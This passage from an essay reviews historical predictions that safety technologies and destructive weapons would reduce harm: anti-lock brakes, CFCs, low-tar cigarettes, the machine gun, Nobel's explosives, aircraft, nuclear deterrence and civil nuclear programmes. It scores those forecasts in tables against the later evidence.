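When a driver brakes too hard, the wheels can lock, and the car slides without responding to the steering wheel. Anti-lock brakes sense this and release and reapply the brake many times a second, so the driver can still steer. In 494 straight-line test stops with the system on, no car swung sideways (Kahane and Dang 2009, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*). Stopping distances fell by 14 percent on wet roads but rose by 28 percent on gravel. In 1986 Klaus Langwieder used German crash records to predict that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes.

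An experiment with taxis in Munich had already begun to test whether that would happen. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, describes how researchers randomly gave drivers taxis with or without anti-lock brakes and recorded their accidents from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment mattered because riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy the brakes, which could explain why German insurers had found more crashes among cars that had them.

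The taxis with anti-lock brakes did not have fewer accidents overall. Pfafferott says they had somewhat more, while Evans reports no net change but a different mix of crash types. The researchers also found that drivers paid less attention because they felt safer. But the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, and Evans concluded in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that total harm had probably fallen. Evans worked for General Motors, which made anti-lock brakes standard on many of its cars in the early 1990s.

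American data from 1995 to 2007 show a similar split. Kahane and Dang found that anti-lock brakes reduced all crashes by 6 percent for cars and 8 percent for light trucks and vans, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Among cars, fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13 percent, while fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road rose by 9 percent. In the early 1990s, when the brakes were new to most people, that rise had been 28 percent.

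The formula measures how much of the gain disappeared but doesn't identify the cause. Researchers at the US road safety agency checked whether risk compensation could explain these crashes and found little evidence of it. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speed of passing cars in Ohio and used their number plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. Many owners surveyed in the same programme didn't know what the brakes did and misunderstood the vibration of the pedal. In other research that Kahane and Dang cite, drivers who had been drinking accounted for nearly all of the early rise in run-off-road crashes. Some of the benefit was also lost for reasons unrelated to the driver's behaviour. Evans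 estimated that on wet roads the brakes made a car 32 percent less likely to hit the one in front but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind.

According to Pfafferott, an OECD expert group thought drivers were more likely to adapt to a device when they could feel what it does, get quick feedback from it, and use it to drive faster. This fits the contrast between belts and brakes, because a driver can try out better brakes on an ordinary trip, while a belt does little that anyone notices until a crash. The group published these conditions in 1990, when it already knew the results for both devices, so this is an explanation rather than a successful prediction.

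Langwieder's forecast assumed that drivers would not change their behavior, although Gibson and Crooks had raised this problem almost fifty years earlier. The Munich results also came before most American cars had antilock brakes, so regulators had good reason not to rely on test tracks alone. But they could hardly have counted one of the main benefits of the brakes, which is that electronic stability control builds on the same hardware. This system brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Kahane and Dang estimate that the two systems together reduce fatal crashes by 15 percent for cars and 27 percent for light trucks and vans.

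### Chlorofluorocarbons

In the 1920s, household refrigerators often used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and a leak could poison a family. Thomas Midgley and colleagues at General Motors looked for a gas that was neither very toxic nor flammable, and found one among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1930 Midgley demonstrated both properties to the American Chemical Society by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it. He was right about both. The gas was safe indoors because it barely reacted with anything, but this also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroyed it.

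James Lovelock, who had invented a detector for tiny traces of gas, reported in 1973 that CFCs had spread over the Atlantic. He added that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard." This was reasonable if the only question was whether such small amounts could poison anyone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked instead where the gas would end up. They worked out that it would drift into the stratosphere over decades, where ultraviolet light would break it apart and release chlorine atoms:

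Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In 1974 Molina and Rowland warned that continued use of CFCs would deplete ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions. The second reaction frees the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Manufacturers replied that the theory was unproven and, correctly, that nobody had measured any loss of ozone caused by CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so waiting until the damage was visible meant accepting much more of it.

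The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7 percent in 1976, 16.5 percent in 1979 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The models behind these estimates had not predicted this drop because they left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds in the polar stratosphere. They had always correctly predicted that ozone would decline, but their estimates of the loss were lowest just before the ozone hole became known.

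The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, initially required only a partial cut in CFCs, but later amendments ended nearly all production. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to their current policies. In the simulation by Newman and colleagues, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065 without controls. The 1974 warning therefore counts as "averted", and enough of the damage happened to show that the danger was real.

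Midgley could not have foreseen the ozone hole in 1930. Scientists were only then working out how ozone forms, and nobody could detect trace amounts of CFCs in the air. But he could have asked where such a stable gas would end up. By the 1960s, when factories were making CFCs in large quantities, chemists had much better tools for answering that question. Countries later replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 they agreed to reduce those as well.

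### Low-tar cigarettes

Wilde illustrated his theory with an imaginary cigarette half as deadly as an ordinary one. He argued that smokers would smoke twice as many and that fewer people would quit. Smokers' desire for nicotine was another reason real low-tar cigarettes failed.

In 1966 the US Public Health Service stated that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine in their smoke would probably do less harm. This was a sensible inference from evidence that people who smoked more were more likely to get lung cancer. Manufacturers reduced the measured tar mainly with filters, and later tiny holes that mixed air into the smoke. But the measurements came from machines that took the same puff every minute. Smokers took bigger, more frequent puffs and often covered the holes with their fingers or lips.

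Some early studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or lower-tar cigarettes. But in 2001 a review by the US National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not clearly benefited public health. Low-tar labels may also have kept people smoking who would otherwise have quit. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarettes since the 1950s had increased the risk of one common type of lung cancer. The evidence therefore suggests that the changes made smoking more dangerous, although nobody can say exactly how many people would have quit without the low-tar brands.

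Regulators could have learned much of this sooner by measuring nicotine in smokers' blood instead of relying on machines. Researchers were doing this by the 1970s, and by 1981 the Surgeon General was warning that smokers might cancel the benefit by smoking differently.

### The predictions scored

Peltzman's claim was about the past, but the table lists it as a prediction about what safety rules do. In the table, a forecast of no effect counts as wrong if later evidence shows a clear effect in either direction.

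| Date | Forecaster | Predicted direction | Way of reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Midgley | CFCs: safer | Single-mechanism | Mixed |
| 1938 | Gibson and Crooks | Better brakes: no change | Single-mechanism | Mixed |
| 1949 | Smeed | Road safety measures: some safer, some more dangerous | Multi-channel | Right |
| 1966 | US Public Health Service | Low-tar cigarettes: safer | Single-mechanism | Wrong |
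| 1973 | Lovelock | CFCs: no danger | Single-mechanism | Wrong |
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland | CFCs: more dangerous | Single-mechanism | Averted |
| 1975 | Peltzman | Car safety rules: no change | Quantitative model | Wrong |
| Early 1980s | Adams | British seat-belt law: no change overall | Multi-channel | Wrong |
| 1986 | Langwieder | Anti-lock brakes: safer | Single-mechanism | Mixed |
| Late 1990s | US government | More seat-belt use: safer | Quantitative model | Right, but probably too high |

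## Weapons that were expected to prevent war

Wilde thought that people in safer cars would take more risks until they faced as much danger as they were used to. Several inventors of weapons made the reverse argument, that governments would take more care to avoid war if it became more dangerous.

### How a terrible weapon could keep the peace

Suppose a government is considering an attack. It puts its chance of winning at *w* and the gain from winning at *G*. It also sees a chance *r* that a terrible weapon will strike its own country and do damage *D*. The attack looks worthwhile if:

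*w* × *G* > *r* × *D*

A more destructive weapon raises *D*, and if *D* is large enough, even certain victory isn't worth the damage. This deters war only under four conditions. Both sides have to know how much damage the weapon would do. Both have to expect it to fall on them, because the size of *D* hardly matters when *r* is close to zero. Both have to be able to refrain from using the weapon, so that a false alarm or a disobedient officer doesn't start a war that neither government wants. And neither side can have a defence, which would lower *r*, or a way to use the weapon on a small scale, which would lower *D*.

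Even a weapon that meets these conditions may not make the world safer. If it makes wars ten times as deadly, it has to make them more than ten times as rare to reduce deaths overall.

### Gatling and smaller armies

Richard Gatling, who patented a hand-cranked machine gun in 1862, later wrote that he had hoped it would reduce the need for large armies, though popular accounts often say he hoped to end war. Early in the American Civil War, he watched troops leave Indianapolis and saw the wounded and dead come back, most of the dead killed by disease. He reasoned that if one man with a gun could do the work of a hundred, the gun would largely "supersede the necessity of large armies", and fewer men would be exposed to battle and sickness. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* quotes this from a letter he wrote twelve years after the war, when he was selling the guns, so it is weak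 evidence of what he thought in 1861.

He had other motives too. His friend Benjamin Harrison, the future president, encouraged him to work on weapons, according to the American Society of Arms Collectors' *The Development of the Gatling Gun* (1991). According to a book passage on the blog Isegoria, his records show that profit drove him, though he always insisted that compassion had come first. In August 1877, after a wave of railway strikes, his company wrote to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad suggesting that the railroad arm itself against the next riot. *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (Harry's Place, 2013) reproduces the letter.

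Gatling was right that the gun would save labour. Rogers wrote in *The Gun of the Age* (1872) that two men could fire 400 rounds a minute with it. But governments kept their soldiers and gave them machine guns, much as the drivers in Evans's experiment used faster acceleration to take smaller gaps in traffic. Governments mobilised more than 60 million men in the First World War. Disease did eventually kill fewer soldiers than weapons did in the British, French and German armies, but mainly because of better sanitation and medicine.

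The Gatling gun did little to deter its owners from fighting. British troops used Gatlings in 1879 against the Zulus, who had none, and American Heritage reports that a single gun killed 473 people in a few minutes.

### Nobel and impossible wars

Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian peace campaigner, recalled two conversations about ending war with her friend Alfred Nobel, who made his fortune from dynamite. In 1876 he told her he wished he could make something so destructive that wars would "become altogether impossible". In Zurich in 1892 he told her that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, because all civilised nations would probably recoil and disband their troops once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second.

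Suttner recalled both remarks from memory and published them long after Nobel's death. Later writers have often treated them as better documented than they are. Andrews, writing for the History channel's website, presents the second as a line from a letter of 1890. Peter Nobel (2001), a descendant of Alfred's brother, writes in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* only that Alfred "is said to have" made the remark, though he has no doubt that Alfred believed in deterrence. The blogger dynomight, in *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, quotes Nobel as adding that war had to become as deadly for civilians at home as for soldiers at the front. That would have been a real insight into the second condition, but dynomight gives no source for it.

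Nobel's letters are better evidence, and they suggest that he didn't rely on weapons alone to prevent war. In January 1893 he wrote to Suttner that all states should agree to turn against the first aggressor, which would make wars impossible. He added that Europe would fall back into barbarism if nobody reformed the existing system within thirty years. Peter Nobel concludes that Alfred came to see joint military action as the most effective way to prevent war. History Today's *How the Nobel Peace Prize Lost its Way* goes further and argues that by 1895 he thought peace required global disarmament under global law. His will, which rewards work to reduce standing armies, fits that reading, but he had bought the Bofors gun factory the year before he signed it.

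Alfred Nobel's prediction that sufficiently destructive weapons would lead nations to disband their armies seems to have a mixed record. His explosives did not end war. Hydrogen bombs later gave governments roughly the power he had imagined, and the great powers have so far avoided using it on each other, but none has disbanded its troops.

### Bloch and the war of trenches

Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway financier in the Russian Empire, published *The Future of War* in Russian in six volumes in 1898. He argued that soldiers with magazine rifles and smokeless powder could fire quickly from a trench without giving away their position, so attackers would suffer terrible losses crossing open ground. He predicted that armies of millions would dig in, neither side would be able to win a decisive battle, and the war would drag on until hunger, bankruptcy and revolution ended it. Bloch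 called a war between great powers "impossible", by which he meant suicidal, since he knew that governments could still start one.

Bloch tried to persuade governments not to go to war. His work probably influenced Tsar Nicholas II, who called the Hague peace conference of 1899. Bloch went there to lobby the delegates, who set up a court of arbitration but did not agree to limit the size of armies.

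The war that began in 1914 looked much as he had described. Trenches soon ran from the Swiss border to the sea, around nine million soldiers died, and the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires collapsed. His main error was to underestimate how long industrial states could keep fighting. They borrowed money, rationed food and fought for more than four years.

Many officers knew how deadly the new rifles were. The historian Michael Howard's essay *Men against Fire* (1984) describes how they watched the Japanese take Russian trenches in 1904 and 1905 despite enormous losses and concluded, unlike Bloch, that troops with enough courage could still win. German planners agreed that a long war would be ruinous, so they planned to defeat France within weeks. Fear of a long war made a fast attack more attractive, and in the crisis of July 1914 it made waiting seem dangerous. Bloch was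 right about the destruction, but each government hoped to avoid it by winning quickly.

### Aircraft

In a letter of June 1917, which appears in Futility Closet's *Forward and Back* (2015), Orville Wright wrote that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to make further wars "practically impossible". They thought it would prevent surprise attacks, and that no country would fight an equal if it knew it could win only by wearing the enemy out. A French peace society had given the brothers medals for the same reason.

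The letter describes what the brothers had thought fourteen years earlier. A letter written closer to the time suggests that they also had other uses in mind. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1905), Chanute, a fellow aviation pioneer, congratulated Wilbur on being ready to supply a flying machine "for use in war at once".

Orville still held to the theory in April 1917, when he argued in an interview quoted by HistoryNet that European governments would never have gone to war if they had foreseen the deadlock aircraft would produce. He was partly right about the deadlock, since pilots could see troops gathering for an attack. But Bloch had publicly predicted a deadlock sixteen years before the war, and governments fought anyway. In 1941, Japan used aircraft to carry out its surprise attack on Pearl Harbor.

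Other people expected aircraft to prevent war through terror. *Engines of Our Ingenuity* describes an article from about 1909 on whether armed airships meant the end of war. The article's writers feared machine-gun fire from the air most, because they thought nobody would be able to aim a bomb. After the First World War, the fear shifted to bombers. Many people in Britain expected a "knock-out blow", an air attack that would destroy a country's cities within days or weeks. *World police for world peace* (2009) describes international control of aviation as the most radical response to this fear. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) shows that campaigners and officials seriously proposed giving a world organisation its own air force, an idea close to Nobel's plan of 1893.

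In 1937 British planners estimated that German bombing could kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a war. It killed about 60,000 British civilians in six years. Fear of bombing made British leaders more cautious during the Munich crisis of 1938, but it didn't stop Hitler, who expected to gain from a war. Poison gas is a better example of deterrence from the same period. Both sides in Europe had large stocks, and each expected the other to retaliate. Neither used gas on the battlefield, but the threat of gas didn't prevent the deadliest war in history.

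### Brodie and the atomic bomb

Bernard Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, made the case for nuclear deterrence within a year of Hiroshima. He examined the conditions that Gatling and Nobel had passed over, starting with defence. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), he recalled the best day of Britain's defence against German flying bombs, when only four of 101 reached London. If those four had been atomic bombs, he noted, the survivors would not have thought it a good result. He also argued that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country's economy, a side with 6,000 would have little advantage over a side with 2,000.

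A country therefore gained almost nothing by striking first if its enemy could still strike back. The military had existed to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." His prediction depended on the United States guaranteeing that it could retaliate after a surprise attack, for example by spreading out its forces and making them independent of the cities. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that guaranteeing retaliation was harder than most people assumed, because an enemy could destroy bombers concentrated on a few bases. From 1960, submarines carrying nuclear missiles made retaliation much more certain.

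Nuclear deterrence may also make smaller wars easier to start. If both sides are sure that neither will risk a nuclear war, each can feel safe fighting a limited one. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem in 1965, and strategists now call it the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan fought over the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. But they kept the fighting limited, so defenders of deterrence can cite Kargil as evidence for their view.

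### Is the long peace real?

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war against each other since 1945, or since 1953 if China was already a great power when it fought the United States in Korea. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that this "long peace" reflects a real change in how states behave.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the relative calm since the Second World War could be luck. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), he analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Most were small, and a few caused most of the deaths. Large wars began about every 6 years until 1939 and about every 13 years afterwards. But when Clauset simulated a world with a constant underlying risk of war, similar quiet periods occurred fairly often. He estimated that the calm would have to last another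 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He compared the number of conflicts with the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight, since a world with more states has more chances for war. He found no long-term decline in how often wars started or how deadly they became. States used force often during the Cold War and less often after it ended. This pattern weakens the claim that nuclear weapons brought peace in general, because they existed in both periods.

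Pinker's defenders can answer that his strongest claim concerns great powers, while Clauset's data include all wars between states. Anyone who chooses the category after seeing the data can make the peace since 1945 look less likely to be chance. Great powers fought each other in about seven wars between 1815 and 1945, or one every 19 years. If wars had kept starting at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years to 2026 would be only about 1.3 percent. If Korea counts as a great-power war, the relevant figure is the chance of at most one, which is about 7 percent. For wars on the scale of the world wars, assuming a rate of perhaps two a century, the chance of none in 81 years is about 19 percent.

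*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, 2020) allowed the distribution of war sizes to shift at an unknown date, and found that wars had probably become less deadly since about 1965. So the statistics neither establish nor rule out a real change, though the case for one is stronger for great powers than for war in general.

Even if the long peace is real, the bomb may not have caused it. Pinker gave more credit to democracy, trade and international organisations, and pointed out that Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 despite Britain's nuclear weapons. Supporters of deterrence reply that it was never supposed to prevent every limited attack. They point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the American and Soviet leaders both backed away from war largely because they feared it would escalate. This is good evidence that nuclear weapons restrained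 them once the crisis had begun, although the crisis was itself caused by Soviet missiles in Cuba.

### Near-accidents

Nuclear war can start by mistake even when leaders want peace. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. The pilots were starting down the runway when an officer drove onto it, flashing his headlights, to stop them. The political scientist Scott Sagan uncovered the story for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and used it to show that a safety device can create danger.

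In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of one. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

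Defenders of deterrence see these cases as evidence that the system works. They argue that people checked the warnings, found the errors and fixed the faults, and that no leader came close to ordering a launch in 1979 or 1983. Critics reply that the checks depended on individuals, and that the same alarm might have ended differently at a time of greater tension. Sagan also found that military organisations often hid failures instead of learning from them.

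Nobody knows how close each incident came to starting a nuclear war. If ten such alarms each had a 1 percent chance of starting one, the total risk was almost 10 percent, and if each had a 0.1 percent chance, it was about 1 percent. But the incidents show that war by mistake was possible, which Brodie's argument about rational governments doesn't cover.

### Why eighty years cannot settle it

Estimating the bomb's net effect on risk requires comparing the wars it prevents with the war it might cause. Suppose that without the bomb, a world war killing 70 million people would have a 1 percent chance of starting each year, or 700,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that the bomb removes this risk completely but could lead to a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The bomb then makes the world safer only if the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 0.07 percent, or about 1 in 1,400.

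Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk is that low would take about 4,300 years without a nuclear war, according to the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars. The chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 89 percent if the true risk were twice the break-even figure and 97 percent if it were half that figure, so people would probably see the same peaceful decades in either case.

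The number of deaths in a nuclear war is just as uncertain. Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the smoke from burning cities and the resulting harvest failures, and estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. With that figure, the break-even risk falls to about 1 in 7,000 a year. The estimate depends on how much soot would rise high into the atmosphere, and other scientists dispute that amount.

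Since history can't supply the probability, researchers have asked people to estimate it. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median nuclear expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. Forecasters with strong track records on other questions gave 1 percent. These are roughly 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year, which fall on opposite sides of the 0.07 percent in the example. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the bomb makes the world safer, even if they agreed on every other number. (The comparison is rough, because a war that kills ten million is much smaller than one that kills a billion.)

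### The argument in 2026

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 provided new evidence for both sides of the debate over nuclear deterrence. NATO countries sent weapons but did not send troops to fight, and Russia did not attack the supply routes inside NATO countries. Deterrence seems to have kept the war from spreading, but it also protected Russia while it fought a conventional war that has killed hundreds of thousands of people. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not stop Ukraine from invading the Kursk region in 2024 or destroying nuclear-capable bombers with drones in 2025. In May 2025, India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, exchanged air and missile strikes for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

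The conditions for deterrence are also changing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and China is rapidly expanding its arsenal. The United States has begun work on Golden Dome, a planned missile shield. If the shield worked well, or if American leaders believed it did, they would have less reason to fear retaliation, and their opponents would have more reason to build weapons that could get past it.

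Few people now claim that a new weapon will be horrible enough to end war. *Alfred Nobel, Technology, and the End of War*, published in The Diplomat in 2021, argued that designers promise speed and precision instead, and that the idea of a clean, accurate war is another delusion. Accurate weapons can spare civilians, but they complicate deterrence because they make limited use more tempting and can put an enemy's missiles at risk.

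### The predictions scored

| Date | Forecaster | Predicted direction | Way of reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 and 1892 | Nobel | Sufficiently destructive weapons: safer | Single-mechanism | Mixed |
| 1877 (recalling 1861) | Gatling | Machine gun: safer, through smaller armies | Single-mechanism | Wrong |
| 1898 | Bloch | Modern rifles and artillery: war ruinous, so governments should avoid it | Multi-channel | Mixed |
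| 1917 (recalling 1903) | Orville Wright | Aircraft: safer | Single-mechanism | Wrong |
| 1937 | British planners | Bombers: more dangerous | Quantitative model | Right, but far too high |
| 1946 | Brodie | Atomic bomb: major war less likely if retaliation is certain | Multi-channel | Open |

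## Civil nuclear technology and the spread of the bomb

Brodie wrote when only the United States had atomic bombs. The danger since then has depended partly on how many other countries built them, which scientists began predicting even before Hiroshima. People also disagreed about whether sharing nuclear technology for electricity and research would slow or speed up the spread of the bomb, known as proliferation.

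### The Franck report

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists working on the bomb in Chicago completed a secret report for the US government. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, and Leo Szilard was a member. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, and that an arms race was certain without international control. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even.

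They reached this conclusion by considering how the United States might stay safe without an agreement. Secrecy would fail because the basic physics was common knowledge, Soviet scientists had understood its implications in 1940, and the project's staff would scatter to universities after the war. Cornering the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not prevent a surprise attack, and a rival who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. The only other protection they could think of was spreading American cities and factories so widely that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking.

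The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Officials with more information than the committee had made worse predictions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years. Three weeks after the test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. But the committee was a little lucky with its timing, because Soviet spies had stolen the design of the American plutonium bomb. Historians usually estimate that this saved the Soviets a year or two, so they would probably have succeeded within "a few years" without the stolen design.

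The committee was right about the arms race but expected the Soviet Union to catch up much too soon. In 1955 the United States had about ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which caught up only in the late 1970s. The world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. The committee also underestimated the bomb's power. It suggested that a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years, but the first test reached that five weeks after the prediction.

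The Franck Report predicted that a nuclear arms race would probably lead to war, and that prediction remains unresolved. Part of its argument was that the United States would struggle to retaliate after a surprise attack, which became much less true once submarines carried nuclear missiles. The report also warned that bombing Japan without warning would destroy the trust needed for international control, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The United States bombed Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control the following year. Nobody can tell whether a demonstration would have changed that, since Stalin already had a small bomb programme and distrusted the Americans.

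### Kennedy's 25 nuclear powers

By 1963 Britain and France had the bomb too. At a press conference that March, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful," there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. He didn't explain the basis for these numbers. He thought so many nuclear powers would be dangerous because people had spent more of their history at war than at peace, and hated to accept defeat.

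In 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow warned that if the arms race continued, China and several other countries would have nuclear bombs within six years, and some bombs would certainly go off within ten. China did test one in 1964, but no nuclear weapon exploded outside of tests in the ten years after his warning.

The actual number of nuclear powers in 1975 was six or seven. China had joined the first four, Israel had almost certainly built bombs in secret, and India had exploded a device but had no usable weapon. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

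Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so judging it requires knowing whether governments prevented the spread he feared. The test ban he wanted can't have contributed much, because the treaty signed in August 1963 still allowed underground tests, and India's 1974 test was underground.

There is a stronger case that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has limited the spread of the bomb. It recognises five nuclear powers, and the other members promise not to build bombs and accept inspections in return for access to civil technology. Of the four countries that have acquired the bomb since 1970, three had not signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. But countries that want a bomb have good reason not to sign, so the treaty's members may be mostly countries that would not have built one anyway. Inspections were also imperfect. By 1992, while still a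 member, North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

There is more direct evidence that American pressure on allies worked. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, after the United States threatened to withdraw its protection and nuclear supplies. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) describes a 1977 meeting at which most Taiwanese officials said they had to accept American demands. They expected nuclear plants to soon provide half of Taiwan's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

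Miller lists 28 other countries that built or began building nuclear power plants but did not pursue the bomb between 1945 and 2009. Only four of them seriously considered it. Some of the rest, such as Japan and West Germany, had American protection and might have been more interested in the bomb without it.

By the coding Miller uses, 17 countries have pursued the bomb since 1954, and seven of them got it. If all 17 had succeeded, there would have been 20 nuclear powers, counting the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. But six of the programmes (in Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Syria) seem to have become serious only after 1975, so a rough upper limit for that year is 14. Kennedy's figure for 1975 would therefore probably have been too high even if nobody had stopped any of the programmes. His broader warning counts as "averted", because several countries were trying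 to build bombs and governments persuaded some of them to stop.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, farming and medicine. This would leave less for bombs. The programme became known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was meant to spread civil nuclear technology while checking that nobody used its help for military purposes.

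Civil nuclear technology did not shrink nuclear arsenals. The United States had about 1,200 warheads in 1953 and more than 18,000 in 1960. It is harder to judge whether the technology slowed the spread of the bomb, because much of the equipment serves both civil and military purposes.

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Most power plants run on uranium enriched to at most about 5 percent uranium-235, but the same centrifuges can enrich it to the 90 percent typical of weapons. A reactor also creates plutonium as its uranium absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium from the used fuel. Even without centrifuges or a reprocessing plant, a civil programme trains people who could work on a bomb and gives a government an innocent reason to buy equipment.

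India's first nuclear test shows how civil technology can help a country build a bomb. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. India built its own reprocessing plant and used plutonium from the reactor for its test in May 1974. It had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion." No international inspectors monitored the reactor, so the case is strong evidence against sharing technology on trust but weaker evidence against sharing it under inspection, as Eisenhower had promised.

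Critics had seen the danger before the test. In 1966, Leonard Beaton called Atoms for Peace "one of the most inexplicable political fantasies in history" (quoted in Hymans 2011, *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*). A later critic, Henry Sokolski, thought the bomb would have spread without the programme, but less widely and much later.

Hymans argues that civil help can also weaken a weapons programme. Yugoslavia got generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and western Europe when there were few controls. Its scientists made contacts abroad, which made them more willing to challenge the government or leave the country, and the nuclear programme eventually collapsed. This is a single case, but it contradicts the assumption that a country gains whatever its suppliers give it.

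### Fuhrmann and Miller

*Spreading Temptation* (Matthew Fuhrmann, 2009) tested the critics' claim that civil nuclear help spreads the bomb, using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Fuhrmann used statistical models to compare countries that received more or less help, and studied India and Pakistan in detail. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. He found that even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the likelihood.

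A government may seek civil nuclear help because it already wants a bomb, which could explain some of the association. Other researchers got different results. In Philipp Bleek's models, which Hymans discusses, countries with more civil help were sometimes less likely to get the bomb. Bleek didn't believe that help could have this effect and suspected the models were missing some other factor.

Miller studied nuclear power plants instead of agreements. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000 and checked whether each started pursuing a bomb the following year.

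| Situation | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting to pursue a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, but 0.51 percent of 780 is only four cases. One of them is Iran, which had stopped building its reactor before it began work on a bomb. Miller ran nine regression models, most of which adjusted for factors such as wealth, industry and military threats. Power programmes had no statistically significant effect in any of them, and in seven the estimate was slightly negative. In one of the other two, which adjusted for wealth and industry, a power programme was associated with 40 percent higher odds of pursuing a bomb, and an industrial base with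 about seven times the odds.

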